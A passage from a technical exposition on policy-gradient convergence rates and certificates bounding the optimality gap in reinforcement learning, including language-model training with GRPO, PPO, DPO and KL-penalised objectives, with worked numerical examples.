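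Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how many steps are enough for various methods to reach a given gap. Suppose a toy problem has 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and D = 10, no policy can earn more than 10, and the target gap is 0.1. Gradient ascent on the table of probabilities is guaranteed to reach that gap within about 10¹³ steps. The *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change rather than its weights, is guaranteed to reach it within 2 / ((1 − γ)² × 0.1), or 2,000 steps. TRPO and PPO were developed from this method.

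The figure of 2,000 depends on no unknown quantity, so here a rate known in advance bounds the gap after a given number of steps. However, every update requires the exact advantage of every action in every state. When the parameterization cannot represent every policy, the bound gains two terms, one for errors in estimating the advantages and one for errors in representing them. Neither term shrinks with more steps, and the second is multiplied by D.

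### The rate for softmax policies

A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. This brings back the problem from the two-response example. The gradient for an action's score contains that action's current probability as a factor, so it is almost zero for an excellent action that the policy almost never takes.

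Agarwal and colleagues proved that tabular softmax policy gradient converges to the optimum if training starts from every state with positive probability and takes small enough steps. They gave no rate, and conjectured that convergence might be exponentially slow.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied one. For a single prompt with one best response y*, they proved that

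gap ≤ ‖∇J‖ / π(y*),

and, after t steps with a suitable step size,

gap ≤ 5 / (c² t),

where c is the lowest probability that y* has had at any point in training. They also proved that no faster rate than 1/t is possible for this method.

A problem with three responses, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, shows how much the constant matters. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When Mei and colleagues swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the response worth 0.9, the best response became rarer, and training needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from that response. An engineer watching the second run would have seen the reward climb and go flat just below 0.9, with nothing in the curve to show that a response worth 1.0 existed.

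If the policy starts with equal probabilities for K responses, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. For the three responses above, that is 45/t. The matching lower bound is about 0.0017/t, so even in this tiny problem the upper and lower bounds on the gap differ by a factor of about 27,000. For a long response, which has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, the upper bound is too large to be useful to a developer.

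The two-response example makes the time scale explicit. With very small steps, training becomes a continuous flow in which θ changes at the rate p(1 − p). Since p itself changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p),

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Integrating gives the time to reach p = 0.5 from a starting probability p₀:

t = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

From p₀ = 0.01 this takes about 108 units of time, and from p₀ = 0.001 about 1,013. The slower run spends its first 905 units getting from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, which would look like a failed experiment on an ordinary plot.

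The theorem holds for both runs. In the flow, the bound is 1/(c²t) with c = p₀. It guarantees a gap of 0.5 only after 20,000 units of time for the faster run and 2 million for the slower one, far longer than either run takes. Using even this loose bound requires knowing the starting probability of the good response. With a 0-or-1 reward, that probability is the pass rate, which already gives the distance to the best of all policies without any theorem. With a reward model, the best response may be a text that nobody has sampled.

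Mei and colleagues proved that adding a reward for entropy makes the gap shrink exponentially, but this gap is to a different optimum, which spreads its probability over several responses. They suggest training with the entropy term first and removing it later. The right time to remove it depends on how much better the best response is than the second best, which is unknown. The method therefore needs its own stopping rule, and they propose removing the term when the policy has almost stopped changing.

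### Convergence that takes exponentially long

A rate of 1/t sounds fast, but the constant in front of it can grow enormously with the size of the problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks in which it does. There are at most three actions per state, the gradients are exact, and the policy begins with equal probabilities. Training also starts from every state equally often, so poor coverage is not to blame. For some constants c₁ and c₂, the number of steps needed to bring the average gap down to 0.07 is at least

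(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))),

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the reward matters. The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The tasks are chains of key states in which the right action at one state gives a higher return than the alternatives only once the policy has learned the right actions at later states. Until then a worse action looks better, so the policy chooses the right one less and less often, and the longer this lasts, the longer it takes to recover. Li and colleagues show that if a key state takes t steps to learn, the key state two places later takes at least about t^1.5 steps. Ignoring constants, if the first states take 1,000 steps, the third takes at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

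These worst cases show that a run can be guaranteed to converge to the global optimum and still make no useful progress in any realistic time. They were built to be hard, so they are not evidence that language models behave this way. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to a near-zero probability for the optimal action, as in the two-response example.

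Other methods avoid this problem. The natural policy gradient does not have this dependence on the number of states. *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient ascent on a table of probabilities converges with any constant step size and reaches the optimum in finitely many steps. The proof of finite convergence relies on the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a suboptimal action under the optimal policy, which is another number that nobody knows before solving the problem.

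### The gradient gap in language-model training

The theory so far covers the tabular case. Suk and Duan analysed training with verifiable rewards directly. Their analysis centres on the *gradient gap*, the difference g⁺ − g⁻ in the gradient formula from the previous section. Despite its name, the gradient gap is a direction in weight space and does not measure the optimality gap.

Their analysis follows the log-odds of success, log(J/(1 − J)). Suppose a training step has length η and its direction has alignment m with the gradient gap, meaning the component of the gradient gap along that direction. The log-odds then change by

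η × m, with an error of at most (L + 8G²) × η².

G limits how long the vector ∇ log π can be and L how quickly it can change. The gain grows in proportion to the step size and the possible error with its square, so a small enough step in a good direction always helps and a large one may not. If every step satisfies η ≤ m / (2(L + 8G²)), then after K steps

J_K ≥ J₀ / (J₀ + (1 − J₀) e^(−M/2)),

where M is the sum of η × m over all steps. With M = 10, a prompt that started at a pass rate of 10 percent must have reached at least 94 percent, but one that started at 0.1 percent is sure only of 13 percent.

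Training can collapse if the step size is above the threshold. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every update points in a helpful direction, yet a constant step size that is too large lowers the pass rate at every step until it reaches zero.

Training can also stall below 100 percent. If M stays bounded and the squared steps have a finite sum, the log-odds can rise only by a limited amount. If that limit is 3, a run that starts at a pass rate of 10 percent can never exceed 69 percent. In an extension of the theory that treats each token separately, the safe step is inversely proportional to response length and, as J approaches 1, proportional to 1 − J. GRPO's effective step shrinks only with the square root of 1 − J, so at a pass rate of 99 percent it is about ten times larger than a step that shrinks in proportion to 1 − J.

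In the two-response example, the time to reach p = 0.5 depends heavily on the step size. There θ is the log-odds, and the gradient gap is 1. If the software rescales every step so that θ rises at a constant speed of 1, the time falls from 1,013 units to 6.9 for the slower run and from 108 to 4.6 for the faster one, even though the policies, rewards and optimum are unchanged.

Suk and Duan tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion weights, on three sets of problems. Accuracy rose with the accumulated alignment, roughly along the S-shaped curve the formula predicts. In a smaller simulation with 100 possible answers, performance on individual problems improved either quickly or hardly at all.

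A developer would gain little from using M as a gauge, because it summarises progress already made, which sampling measures more directly. Suk and Duan prove that the pass rate tends to 1 exactly when M grows without limit, but no finite record of a run can show whether M will keep growing. That depends on whether the network still has useful directions to move in. Suk and Duan acknowledge that in real language models the alignment may fade, and that one update may help some prompts while doing little for others.

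### Recent results for GRPO, PPO and DPO

Other recent theorems cover algorithms closer to those developers run, but each is weaker in some other way. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) covers Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. It allows for gradients estimated from samples and proves that the average squared gradient norm falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound on the typical gradient norm therefore takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem does not bound the gap, so a policy at p = 0.001 in the two-response example would satisfy the gradient bound.

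*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds GRPO's optimality gap and shows how the bound depends on the group size and the number of prompts per batch. It assumes the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, a form of gradient dominance in which the gap is at most a fixed constant times the squared gradient norm. The proof therefore assumes the step from gradient to gap that is missing in practice. The two-response example violates this condition because the gap divided by the squared gradient grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. This ratio is 8 at p = 0.5, about 1,000 at p = 0.999 and about a million at p = 0.001. A constant exists only if the weights stay within a bounded region, and its size then depends on how rare the good response becomes there.

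PPO is harder to analyse because it clips its objective and takes repeated gradient steps on the same data. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) bounds the gradient of the clipped surrogate as part of a convergence proof, assuming that rewards and ∇ log π are bounded. When rewards are not discounted, the bound grows with the square of the episode length. If rewards and ∇ log π are each limited to a magnitude of 1, the bound is 2 million for a response of 1,000 tokens.

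Huang and colleagues proved global convergence for a simplified version, PPO-Lite. The policy has to be a softmax of scores that are linear in fixed features, there must be a KL penalty, and the clipping range must be wide enough. In a companion result, the bound on training effort is proportional to

C_base / ε²,

where ε is the target gap and C_base reflects how well the starting model already covers good responses. Halving the target quadruples the bound. The coverage constant has returned here, in a theorem aimed at language models, and it still refers to the policy that training is trying to find.

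Similar restrictions apply to learning from human preferences. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares RLHF with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes linear rewards and *log-linear* policies, whose probabilities are a softmax of linear scores. If the true reward and the optimal policy fit these forms, RLHF's gap from optimal depends on the number of features in the reward, and DPO's on the number in the policy. RLHF therefore seems to do better when there are few comparisons and the reward has far fewer features than the policy. For both methods, the error from imperfect optimisation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

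This analysis bounds a policy's distance from optimal under the true reward. When no linear reward matches the true one, RLHF's bound contains an additional constant that more data cannot remove, while DPO can limit the effect of the mismatch through the strength of its KL penalty. To evaluate the bound, a developer would need to know the size of the mismatch, which requires the true reward.

### Assumptions and practice

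Newer papers relax some of the classical conditions, but none of the results described here drops all of them.

| Condition in the theorems | Where it appears | Usual practice with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Agarwal and colleagues, Mei and colleagues, Li and colleagues | Noisy estimates from a batch of sampled responses |
| A finite table with a separate entry for each action in each state | The same three | Billions of weights shared by vastly more states |
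| Coverage of every state the best policy visits | Bhandari and Russo, Agarwal and colleagues | Training starts from prompts, and the best response may be one the policy almost never writes |
| Step sizes below a threshold | Mei and colleagues, Suk and Duan | Engineers tune the step size by trial, without knowing the constants in the threshold |
| No clipping, or a wide clipping range | Suk and Duan, Huang and colleagues | PPO and GRPO usually clip within a narrow range |
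| Fresh samples from the current policy | *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* | Software often takes several steps per batch or uses responses from slightly older weights |

Training can still succeed when these conditions are broken. Language models improve greatly under reinforcement learning, often faster than the bounds imply, partly because they start from a policy that already gives good responses a reasonable probability. But when a condition fails, the bound on the gap between the trained policy and an optimal one no longer applies.

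Even when every condition holds, a convergence rate describes a whole family of runs, and those runs can be at very different points after the same number of steps. The two flows above, which start from p = 0.01 and p = 0.001, follow the same equation towards the same optimum, and a 1/t rate applies to both. After 500 units of time, the first has a pass rate of 99.7 percent and the second 0.2 percent, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how close a run is to optimal.

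## When can the distance be computed?

Evaluating a finished policy sometimes bounds its optimality gap, regardless of how it was trained. In the simplest case, a checker gives a reward of at most 1, so the gap is at most 1 minus the pass rate.

A sample of prompts turns this into a certificate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, a policy with an average reward of p̂ on n fresh prompts satisfies

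gap ≤ 1 − p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 prompts and 95 percent confidence, the last term is 0.039. A policy that averages 0.97 is therefore less than 0.07 below the best of all policies, and also less than 0.07 below the best that its network can represent. Its developer knows that further training on this reward can add little.

For a policy that averages 0.60, the same formula gives 0.44, whether the best average the network can reach is 0.61 or 0.99. If 5 percent of the prompts have a broken test that no response can pass, the bound stays at about 0.05 or more even for the best policy. With a reward model, the method may not work at all, because many reward models have no maximum score. Capping the score at 1 helps only if some response comes close to the cap.

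A tighter bound has to use more information about the task than its maximum reward. Such a bound exists for tasks with few enough states to list.

### The advantage gap function

Ju and Lan derive theirs from advantages. They work with costs, which a policy should make small, but the argument is the same for rewards. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the current policy expects from state s onwards, and V*(s) the total under the best policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the gain from taking action a once in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The *advantage gap function* is the largest such gain:

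g(s) = max over actions a of A(s, a).

It is never negative, because the advantages of the policy's own choices average zero. Ju and Lan prove that in every state

g(s) ≤ V*(s) − V(s) ≤ (largest g in any state) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The quantity in the middle is the optimality gap from state s. Both outer quantities depend only on the current policy and the rules of the task.

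The proof uses the *performance difference lemma*, an exact formula for how much better one policy is than another. Let a second policy π′ act from state s, and call the states and actions it passes through s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Then

V′(s) − V(s) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γ A(s₁, a₁) + γ² A(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the advantages are those of the first policy. To see why, note that A(s₀, a₀) is the expected value of r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀), with r₀ the first reward, and that the later advantages have the same form. Substitute these expressions into the sum. The rewards add up to V′(s). The term γV(s₁) from the first advantage cancels against −γV(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step, so only −V(s₀) remains.

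For the upper bound, let π′ be the best policy. None of its advantages can exceed the largest g, and the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the sum is at most the largest g divided by 1 − γ. For the lower bound, let π′ choose the action with the largest advantage in every state. Each advantage in the sum is then the value of g at the state visited. None of these values is negative, and the first is g(s), so the return of π′ from s is at least g(s) higher than the current policy's. The best policy's return is at least as high as that of π′.

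The exact gap depends on which states the best policy visits, which was also the unknown quantity in the bounds of Agarwal and colleagues. Taking the maximum over all states removes this unknown but loosens the bound. The maximum is unnecessary when both policies being compared are available. *From Black Box to Executable Logic (2026)* uses advantages to compute an exact bound on the difference in return between a teacher policy and a student policy. This bound, also called an advantage-gap certificate, limits the student's distance from the teacher, but the teacher may itself be far from optimal.

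### A machine with two states

Ju and Lan illustrate their argument with a task that has two states and two actions, which can be recast as a machine that is either working or broken. A working machine earns 1 per period. A broken one earns nothing but always works again in the next period. If the operator of a working machine is careful, it breaks with probability 0.1, and if the operator is careless, it always breaks. Let γ be 0.9.

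Suppose the current policy is always careless. The machine then alternates between the two states, which gives V(working) = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and V(broken) = 4.74. Being careful once and careless afterwards is worth

1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 5.26 + 0.1 × 4.74) = 5.69,

so g(working) is 0.426. In the broken state the choice of action makes no difference, and g(broken) is 0. The theorem places the gap from the working state between 0.426 and 0.426/0.1 = 4.26.

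The best policy, which is always careful, is worth 9.17 from the working state, so the true gap is 3.91. The lemma gives this number exactly, because under the best policy the machine spends 9.17 discounted periods in the working state, and 9.17 × 0.426 = 3.91. The certificate replaces the unknown 9.17 with 10, its largest possible value.

Ju and Lan chose the task to show a weakness of many convergence theorems, which bound only the average gap over the states that the best policy visits. If a careful operator breaks the machine with probability 0.001, the best policy spends about 0.1 percent of its time in the broken state. An average gap of 0.01 then implies only that the gap in the broken state is at most about 10, which is the most any policy could earn. The advantage gap function bounds the gap in each state.

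### The same bound from linear programming

In the workshop example, prices that met a set of constraints gave an upper bound. A task with finitely many states has a linear program of the same kind, in which each state s has a number v(s) instead of a price:

minimise the average of v(s) over the starting states

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × E[ v(next state) ] for every state s and action a.

Any numbers that meet all the constraints are upper bounds on the optimal values, V*. The current policy's values, V, usually break some of these constraints. V falls short of the constraint for action a in state s by the advantage A(s, a).

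Adding a large enough constant c to every value fixes the violated constraints. The left side of each constraint rises by c and the right side by only γc, so each constraint gains (1 − γ)c of slack. Setting c to the largest g divided by 1 − γ just covers the worst shortfall. For the machine, c is 4.26 and the repaired values are 9.53 and 9.00, both above the true optima of 9.17 and 8.26. The upper half of Ju and Lan's theorem is therefore a duality gap.

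### Exact values and sampled values

When the rules of a task are known, computing the certificate is routine. One of Ju and Lan's test problems, GridWorld, is a 20-by-20 grid with one target and several traps. The agent moves in four directions, each step carries a penalty of 1, and 5 percent of the time a different move, picked at random, replaces the chosen one. Finding the policy's values means solving 400 linear equations, and g is then computed from 1,600 advantages, one for each move in each square.

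Ju and Lan treated a run as finished when g was zero up to rounding error, or when the best action in every state stayed the same from one step to the next. At γ = 0.9, a method that uses g to set its step sizes found an optimal policy in 18 steps. Their theorem guarantees success within a number of steps that depends only on γ and the numbers of states and actions, about 1.7 million here. Checking the actual policy can therefore end a run far earlier than waiting for the worst-case number of steps. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, had not reached an optimal policy after 20,000 steps. The gap function shows that such a run is unfinished, regardless of its reward curve.

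In most reinforcement learning the rules are unknown, and the values have to come from samples. Ju and Lan propose two ways of estimating the bound:

- *Online validation* reuses the samples that training has already drawn. It averages the estimated values and advantages over all the policies so far, so it costs nothing extra, but it describes the average policy of the run rather than the last one.
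- *Offline validation* freezes one policy and draws fresh samples for it. It works for a policy from any algorithm.

Both methods average the advantages before taking the maximum. The order matters because the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be too high, and averaging first removes much of the noise. The errors shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples, but the error in the bound on the optimum is also multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

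Ju and Lan tested both methods on GridWorld with a simulator that could start from any square. The figures below are costs, averaged over ten runs, so the optimal cost is at most the policy's cost, and the certificate gives a lower bound on the optimal cost.

| γ | True cost of the policy | Floor from exact advantages | Offline estimate of the policy's cost | Offline floor under the optimum | Width of the offline range |
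|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.169 | 5.070 | 5.161 | 4.830 | 0.331 |
| 0.95 | 7.629 | 7.344 | 7.623 | 6.598 | 1.025 |
| 0.99 | 25.039 | 20.756 | 23.325 | 7.303 | 16.022 |

At γ = 0.9, an optimal policy could save at most about 6 percent of the estimated cost, which would be a precise enough answer for most purposes. At γ = 0.99, the range allows for a policy with less than a third of the cost. Most of that width comes from sampling error, since exact advantages would have given a range of about 4.3. The online range at γ = 0.99 was even wider, from 3.247 to 32.992.

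These estimated lower bounds are also not quite guaranteed, because Ju and Lan averaged each state's own g instead of using the largest. Averaging gives a tighter bound than the strict version would, but the result can exceed the optimum. It did not do so in their online experiments, and they prove that the expected overshoot shrinks as samples accumulate. When γ is close to 1 and the range is wide, they advise relying on the policy's estimated cost alone, which gives no bound on the optimum.

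### Certificates that an algorithm issues as it learns

A simulator that can start from any state is often unavailable. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents algorithms that don't need one. Before each episode, the algorithm outputs its policy and a bound on how far that policy is from optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these bounds hold for as long as the algorithm runs.

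The algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each outcome, and uses these counts to build an estimated model of the task. It then works backwards from the last step of an episode, computing an optimistic value for every action by adding a margin for uncertainty and a pessimistic value by subtracting one. These margins shrink as the counts grow. The policy takes the action with the highest optimistic value. Since the optimistic value is at least the optimum and the pessimistic value is at most what the policy will earn, the difference between them is a certificate, meaning an upper bound on how far the policy is from optimal.

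An algorithm could satisfy the first requirement by always announcing the largest possible gap, so Dann and colleagues also limit how often the certificates can be large. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of the order of

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

up to logarithms. For small ε the first term dominates, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

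Dann and colleagues ran a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, and changed the mix of situations after 2 million of 4 million episodes. The true gap and the certificate jumped together, and their correlation was 0.94. A user watching the certificate would have noticed the drop in quality. But a high correlation does not mean that the two numbers were close in size. In the basic version of their algorithm for finite tasks, one part of the margin is 45SH² multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the algorithm tries an action in a state more often. For a task of this size and 90 percent confidence, that part alone exceeds 5, the maximum total reward in an episode, until the algorithm has tried the action in that state about 20,000 times. They also give a version with tighter margins.

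Steier (2025) surveys results of this kind in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and recommends releasing a policy only when its certificate is below a tolerance fixed in advance, and withdrawing it if the certificate later rises above that tolerance. In the survey's worked example, a policy for a 10-by-10 grid passes after 5,000 random episodes and 200 targeted ones, with a certificate of 0.12 against a tolerance of 0.15, both as fractions of the maximum return.

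That example seems optimistic. Steier gives a worst-case rate of SAH³/ε² for learning a finite task. With four possible moves, the example's 30 steps and the same accuracy, this comes to about 830,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors. An easy grid may need far fewer, but the survey includes no code showing how the figure of 0.12 was obtained, and Steier acknowledges that it releases no audited tools for computing certificates.

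Steier also stresses that guarantees for finite tasks hold only when the states can be listed. The survey's example is CartPole, a standard exercise that beginners use to test their code. The task is to balance a pole on a cart, and its state consists of four continuous numbers. Dividing each into 10 ranges gives 10,000 states. For episodes of 100 steps and an accuracy of 5 percent of the maximum return, the same rate gives about 800 million episodes.

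### Tasks built around a known optimum

Researchers can also choose a policy and its values first, then construct a task for which both are optimal, as Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) do in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*. The learning algorithm trains without access to this solution, and the researchers then use it to measure the trained policy's distance from optimal.

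The simplest case of their construction has one number, s, as its state. Each step costs s² + a², where a is the action, and the next state is √1.5 × s + a. Suppose the lowest possible total cost from s is 2s². The best action then has to minimise

s² + a² + 2(√1.5 × s + a)²,

and the minimum, at a = −0.816s, is exactly 2s². The assumed cost is therefore consistent, and for this task it is the true optimum. A policy that always chooses a = −s has a total cost of 2.106s², so it is 5.3 percent above the optimum.

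Ouerdane and colleagues built larger versions, including robot arms and vehicles with delayed steering, and trained policies on them with five common algorithms. TD3 came closest to the optimum on arms with random starting positions, while PPO came closest on arms with a fixed starting position and on the vehicles. They also ran PPO on 160 constructed tasks, using one optimiser for half the runs and a close variant of it for the other half. Changing the optimiser altered the variance of the policies' relative cost by a factor of about 2.6.

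These results measure distance from the optimum, which ordinary benchmarks cannot do. They also suggest that a developer cannot assume PPO's typical gap on constructed tasks will hold elsewhere, since the gap changed with the starting positions and the optimiser. A language model's task is defined by its prompts and reward, and nobody knows how to construct a realistic task of this kind by starting from its best policy.

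### Prefixes of a language model

Language models are easier than robots in one respect. Their states are *prefixes* (the prompt plus the tokens so far), and the developer knows exactly how each new token changes them. The formula for g therefore applies without change, but it is hard to evaluate.

A single prompt has about as many prefixes as possible responses, roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, and evaluating even one prefix takes many samples. If about half the continuations from a prefix earn a reward of 1, estimating the value of one next token with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 sampled continuations. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 250 million. Even if every true advantage were zero, noise would make the largest of these 100,000 estimates about 0.04 too high.

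Checking only the prefixes that the policy produces can miss the entire gap. Suppose the response "A B" earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The policy always starts with "C", and after "A" it would always write "D". At the start, switching to "A" gains nothing, because the policy would then write "D". Every prefix the policy visits has g = 0. But after "A", switching to "B" gains 1, and the true gap is 1. The performance difference lemma adds up advantages along the best policy's path, which may never appear in a sample from the current policy.

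Checking all the prefixes would not help much either, because the bound grows with the length of the response. Without discounting, which is the usual choice for language models, the factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes the number of steps. If the largest advantage at any prefix is 0.01 and responses have 1,000 tokens, the bound on the gap is 10, even though the reward cannot exceed 1. The pass rate gives a better bound. To certify a gap of at most 0.05, a developer would have to show that no token at any prefix has an advantage above 0.00005.

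A good language model will almost certainly fail that test. Suppose a policy solves a problem 99.9 percent of the time, so its gap on this prompt is at most 0.001. Some prefixes set out a wrong derivation and stop just before the final answer. If the policy would almost always complete such a prefix with the wrong answer, the correct token has an advantage close to 1 there, and the bound is close to 1,000. The maximum includes this prefix even if the policy would never write it. Even with unlimited computing power, the resulting certificate would therefore be valid but too loose to be useful.

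Like the pass rate, the certificate compares the policy with the best of all policies, because its proof assumes that the policy can change its action in each state independently. In the earlier example of two networks with identical responses, g on the second prompt is 0.999 for both. Network A can achieve that gain, but network B cannot, because none of its weights affect its response to that prompt. For a network with shared weights, the upper bound remains valid but may be very loose, and the lower bound can be false.

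Ju and Lan leave larger and continuous state spaces to future work, and warn that evaluating g accurately there may be intractable. Other theory gives bounds that depend on the number of features describing the states instead of the number of states. For tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Steier gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε². With d = 4,000 features, H = 1,000 steps and ε set to 10 percent of the maximum return, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ episodes before constants. The rate also holds only if the linear form is correct, and Steier cautions that applying such bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can create false confidence. Steier suggests testing the features by their Bellman error on held-out data. But Fujimoto and colleagues showed that the values can have a large error even when the Bellman error is small, so passing this test would not guarantee that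 the certificate is valid.

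## Does a penalty for leaving the starting model make the distance computable?

The pass-rate certificate measures the distance to a lookup table with a correct answer to every prompt. Many RLHF setups instead optimize an objective that includes a KL penalty. With this penalty, the best policy and the optimality gap both have exact formulas, but the gap formula contains one unknown number per prompt. For 0-or-1 rewards, a developer can sometimes estimate that number well enough to get a useful certificate.

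### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt x, the penalised objective is

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and β is the price per nat. The best policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

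The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all possible responses. *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising under constraints. A shorter argument proves it and gives the gap as well. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Now substitute this into J_β. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

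J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the only best policy, its value is β log Z(x), and

gap = β × KL(π‖π*) = β log Z(x) − J_β(π).

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves the same identity averaged over prompts, which gives the gap for a whole task.

A developer can estimate J_β(π) by sampling responses, scoring them, and reading their log-probabilities from the trained and reference networks. Only log Z is missing, and its definition requires a sum over all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ or so possible responses.

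Suppose the reference policy solves a maths problem 1 percent of the time and β is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a correct response against a wrong one by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Z is 221, and the best policy solves the problem 99.6 percent of the time. Its value is only 0.54 because the penalty for moving so far from the reference policy is 0.46. A trained policy that solves the problem 90 percent of the time, with the correct responses in the same proportions as in the reference policy, has a value of 0.518, so its gap is 0.022.

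The pass rate alone does not determine this gap. Another policy might always give one particular correct response, which the reference policy gave once in a million attempts. This new policy has a pass rate of 100 percent, but its penalty is 1.38, so its value is −0.38 and its gap is 0.92. The best policy under the penalty instead keeps all the correct responses in their original proportions.

Like the lookup table, π* is the best of all policies, including those the network can't represent. The difference β log Z − J_β(π) is therefore an upper bound on how far a network's policy π is from the best policy that network can represent, but the bound may be loose.

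### Why preference training never learns Z

DPO, which trains directly on human comparisons, relies on the same formula. It assumes that people prefer response y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the logistic function from the two-response example. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels in the difference:

r⁺ − r⁻ = β log( π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ).

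DPO replaces π* with the trained policy and adjusts its weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The method is practical because Z cancels, so nobody has to compute it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) starts from the same difference and warns that the two methods are equivalent only under an implicit assumption.

The comparisons contain no information about β log Z. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt raises β log Z by 5 but doesn't change the preferences, the DPO loss or the optimal policy. It also raises J_β by 5, so the gap between the two stays the same, but a developer with only comparisons knows neither quantity.

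DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), can be computed from the trained policy, but it can't be used to measure how far that policy is from optimal. Under this reward, Z is the sum of π_ref × (π/π_ref), which is the sum of the policy's own probabilities and therefore 1. Then β log Z and J_β(π) are both zero, so the gap is zero for every policy, however badly trained.

Han and colleagues bound the gap between a DPO-trained policy and the optimum under the true reward. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled comparisons. It also depends on which pairs the labellers see, so it helps a developer decide which pairs to label. To use the bound as a certificate, the developer would have to know how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights at the optimum. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the optimum.

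### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a verifiable reward, all correct responses gain the same factor, so the enormous sum reduces to two terms. If p is the reference policy's pass rate on the prompt, the best value is

V* = β log( 1 − p + p × e^(1/β) ).

When p × e^(1/β) is much larger than 1, V* is close to 1 − β log(1/p). An error in p then has little effect on V*. At β = 0.1, for example, doubling p raises V* by only about 0.07.

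The strength of the penalty determines how good the best policy is and how much rare successes matter:

| β | V* for p = 1% | Pass rate of π* | V* for p = 10⁻⁶ | Pass rate of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 7% | 0.000003 | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | over 99.99% | 0.31 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | over 99.99% | 0.986 | over 99.99% |

For the prompt with p = 1 percent and β = 0.1, sampling gives a good certificate. If 10 of 1,000 reference responses are correct, p is below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, so V* is below 0.59. The true V* is 0.54, so the certificate is only about 0.05 too high, apart from sampling error in J_β(π).

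A developer can compute a certificate for a whole task without estimating the pass rate on each prompt separately. Because V* is concave in p, its average over prompts is at most the value of the formula at the average pass rate. The developer can draw one reference response for each of 1,000 prompts, and 10 successes again give an upper limit of 0.59 on the average V*. This bound is loose when pass rates differ a lot between prompts. If the reference policy solves half the prompts 2 percent of the time and the other half never, the average V* is 0.30, while the bound computed from the average pass rate of 1 percent is 0.54.

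### Estimating V* during training

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, built a training algorithm, A*-PO, around this value. Before training, it draws N responses to each prompt from the reference policy and computes

V̂* = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the N responses ).

During training, it draws one response per prompt from the current policy and reduces the squared error

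( β log(π/π_ref) − (r − V̂*) )².

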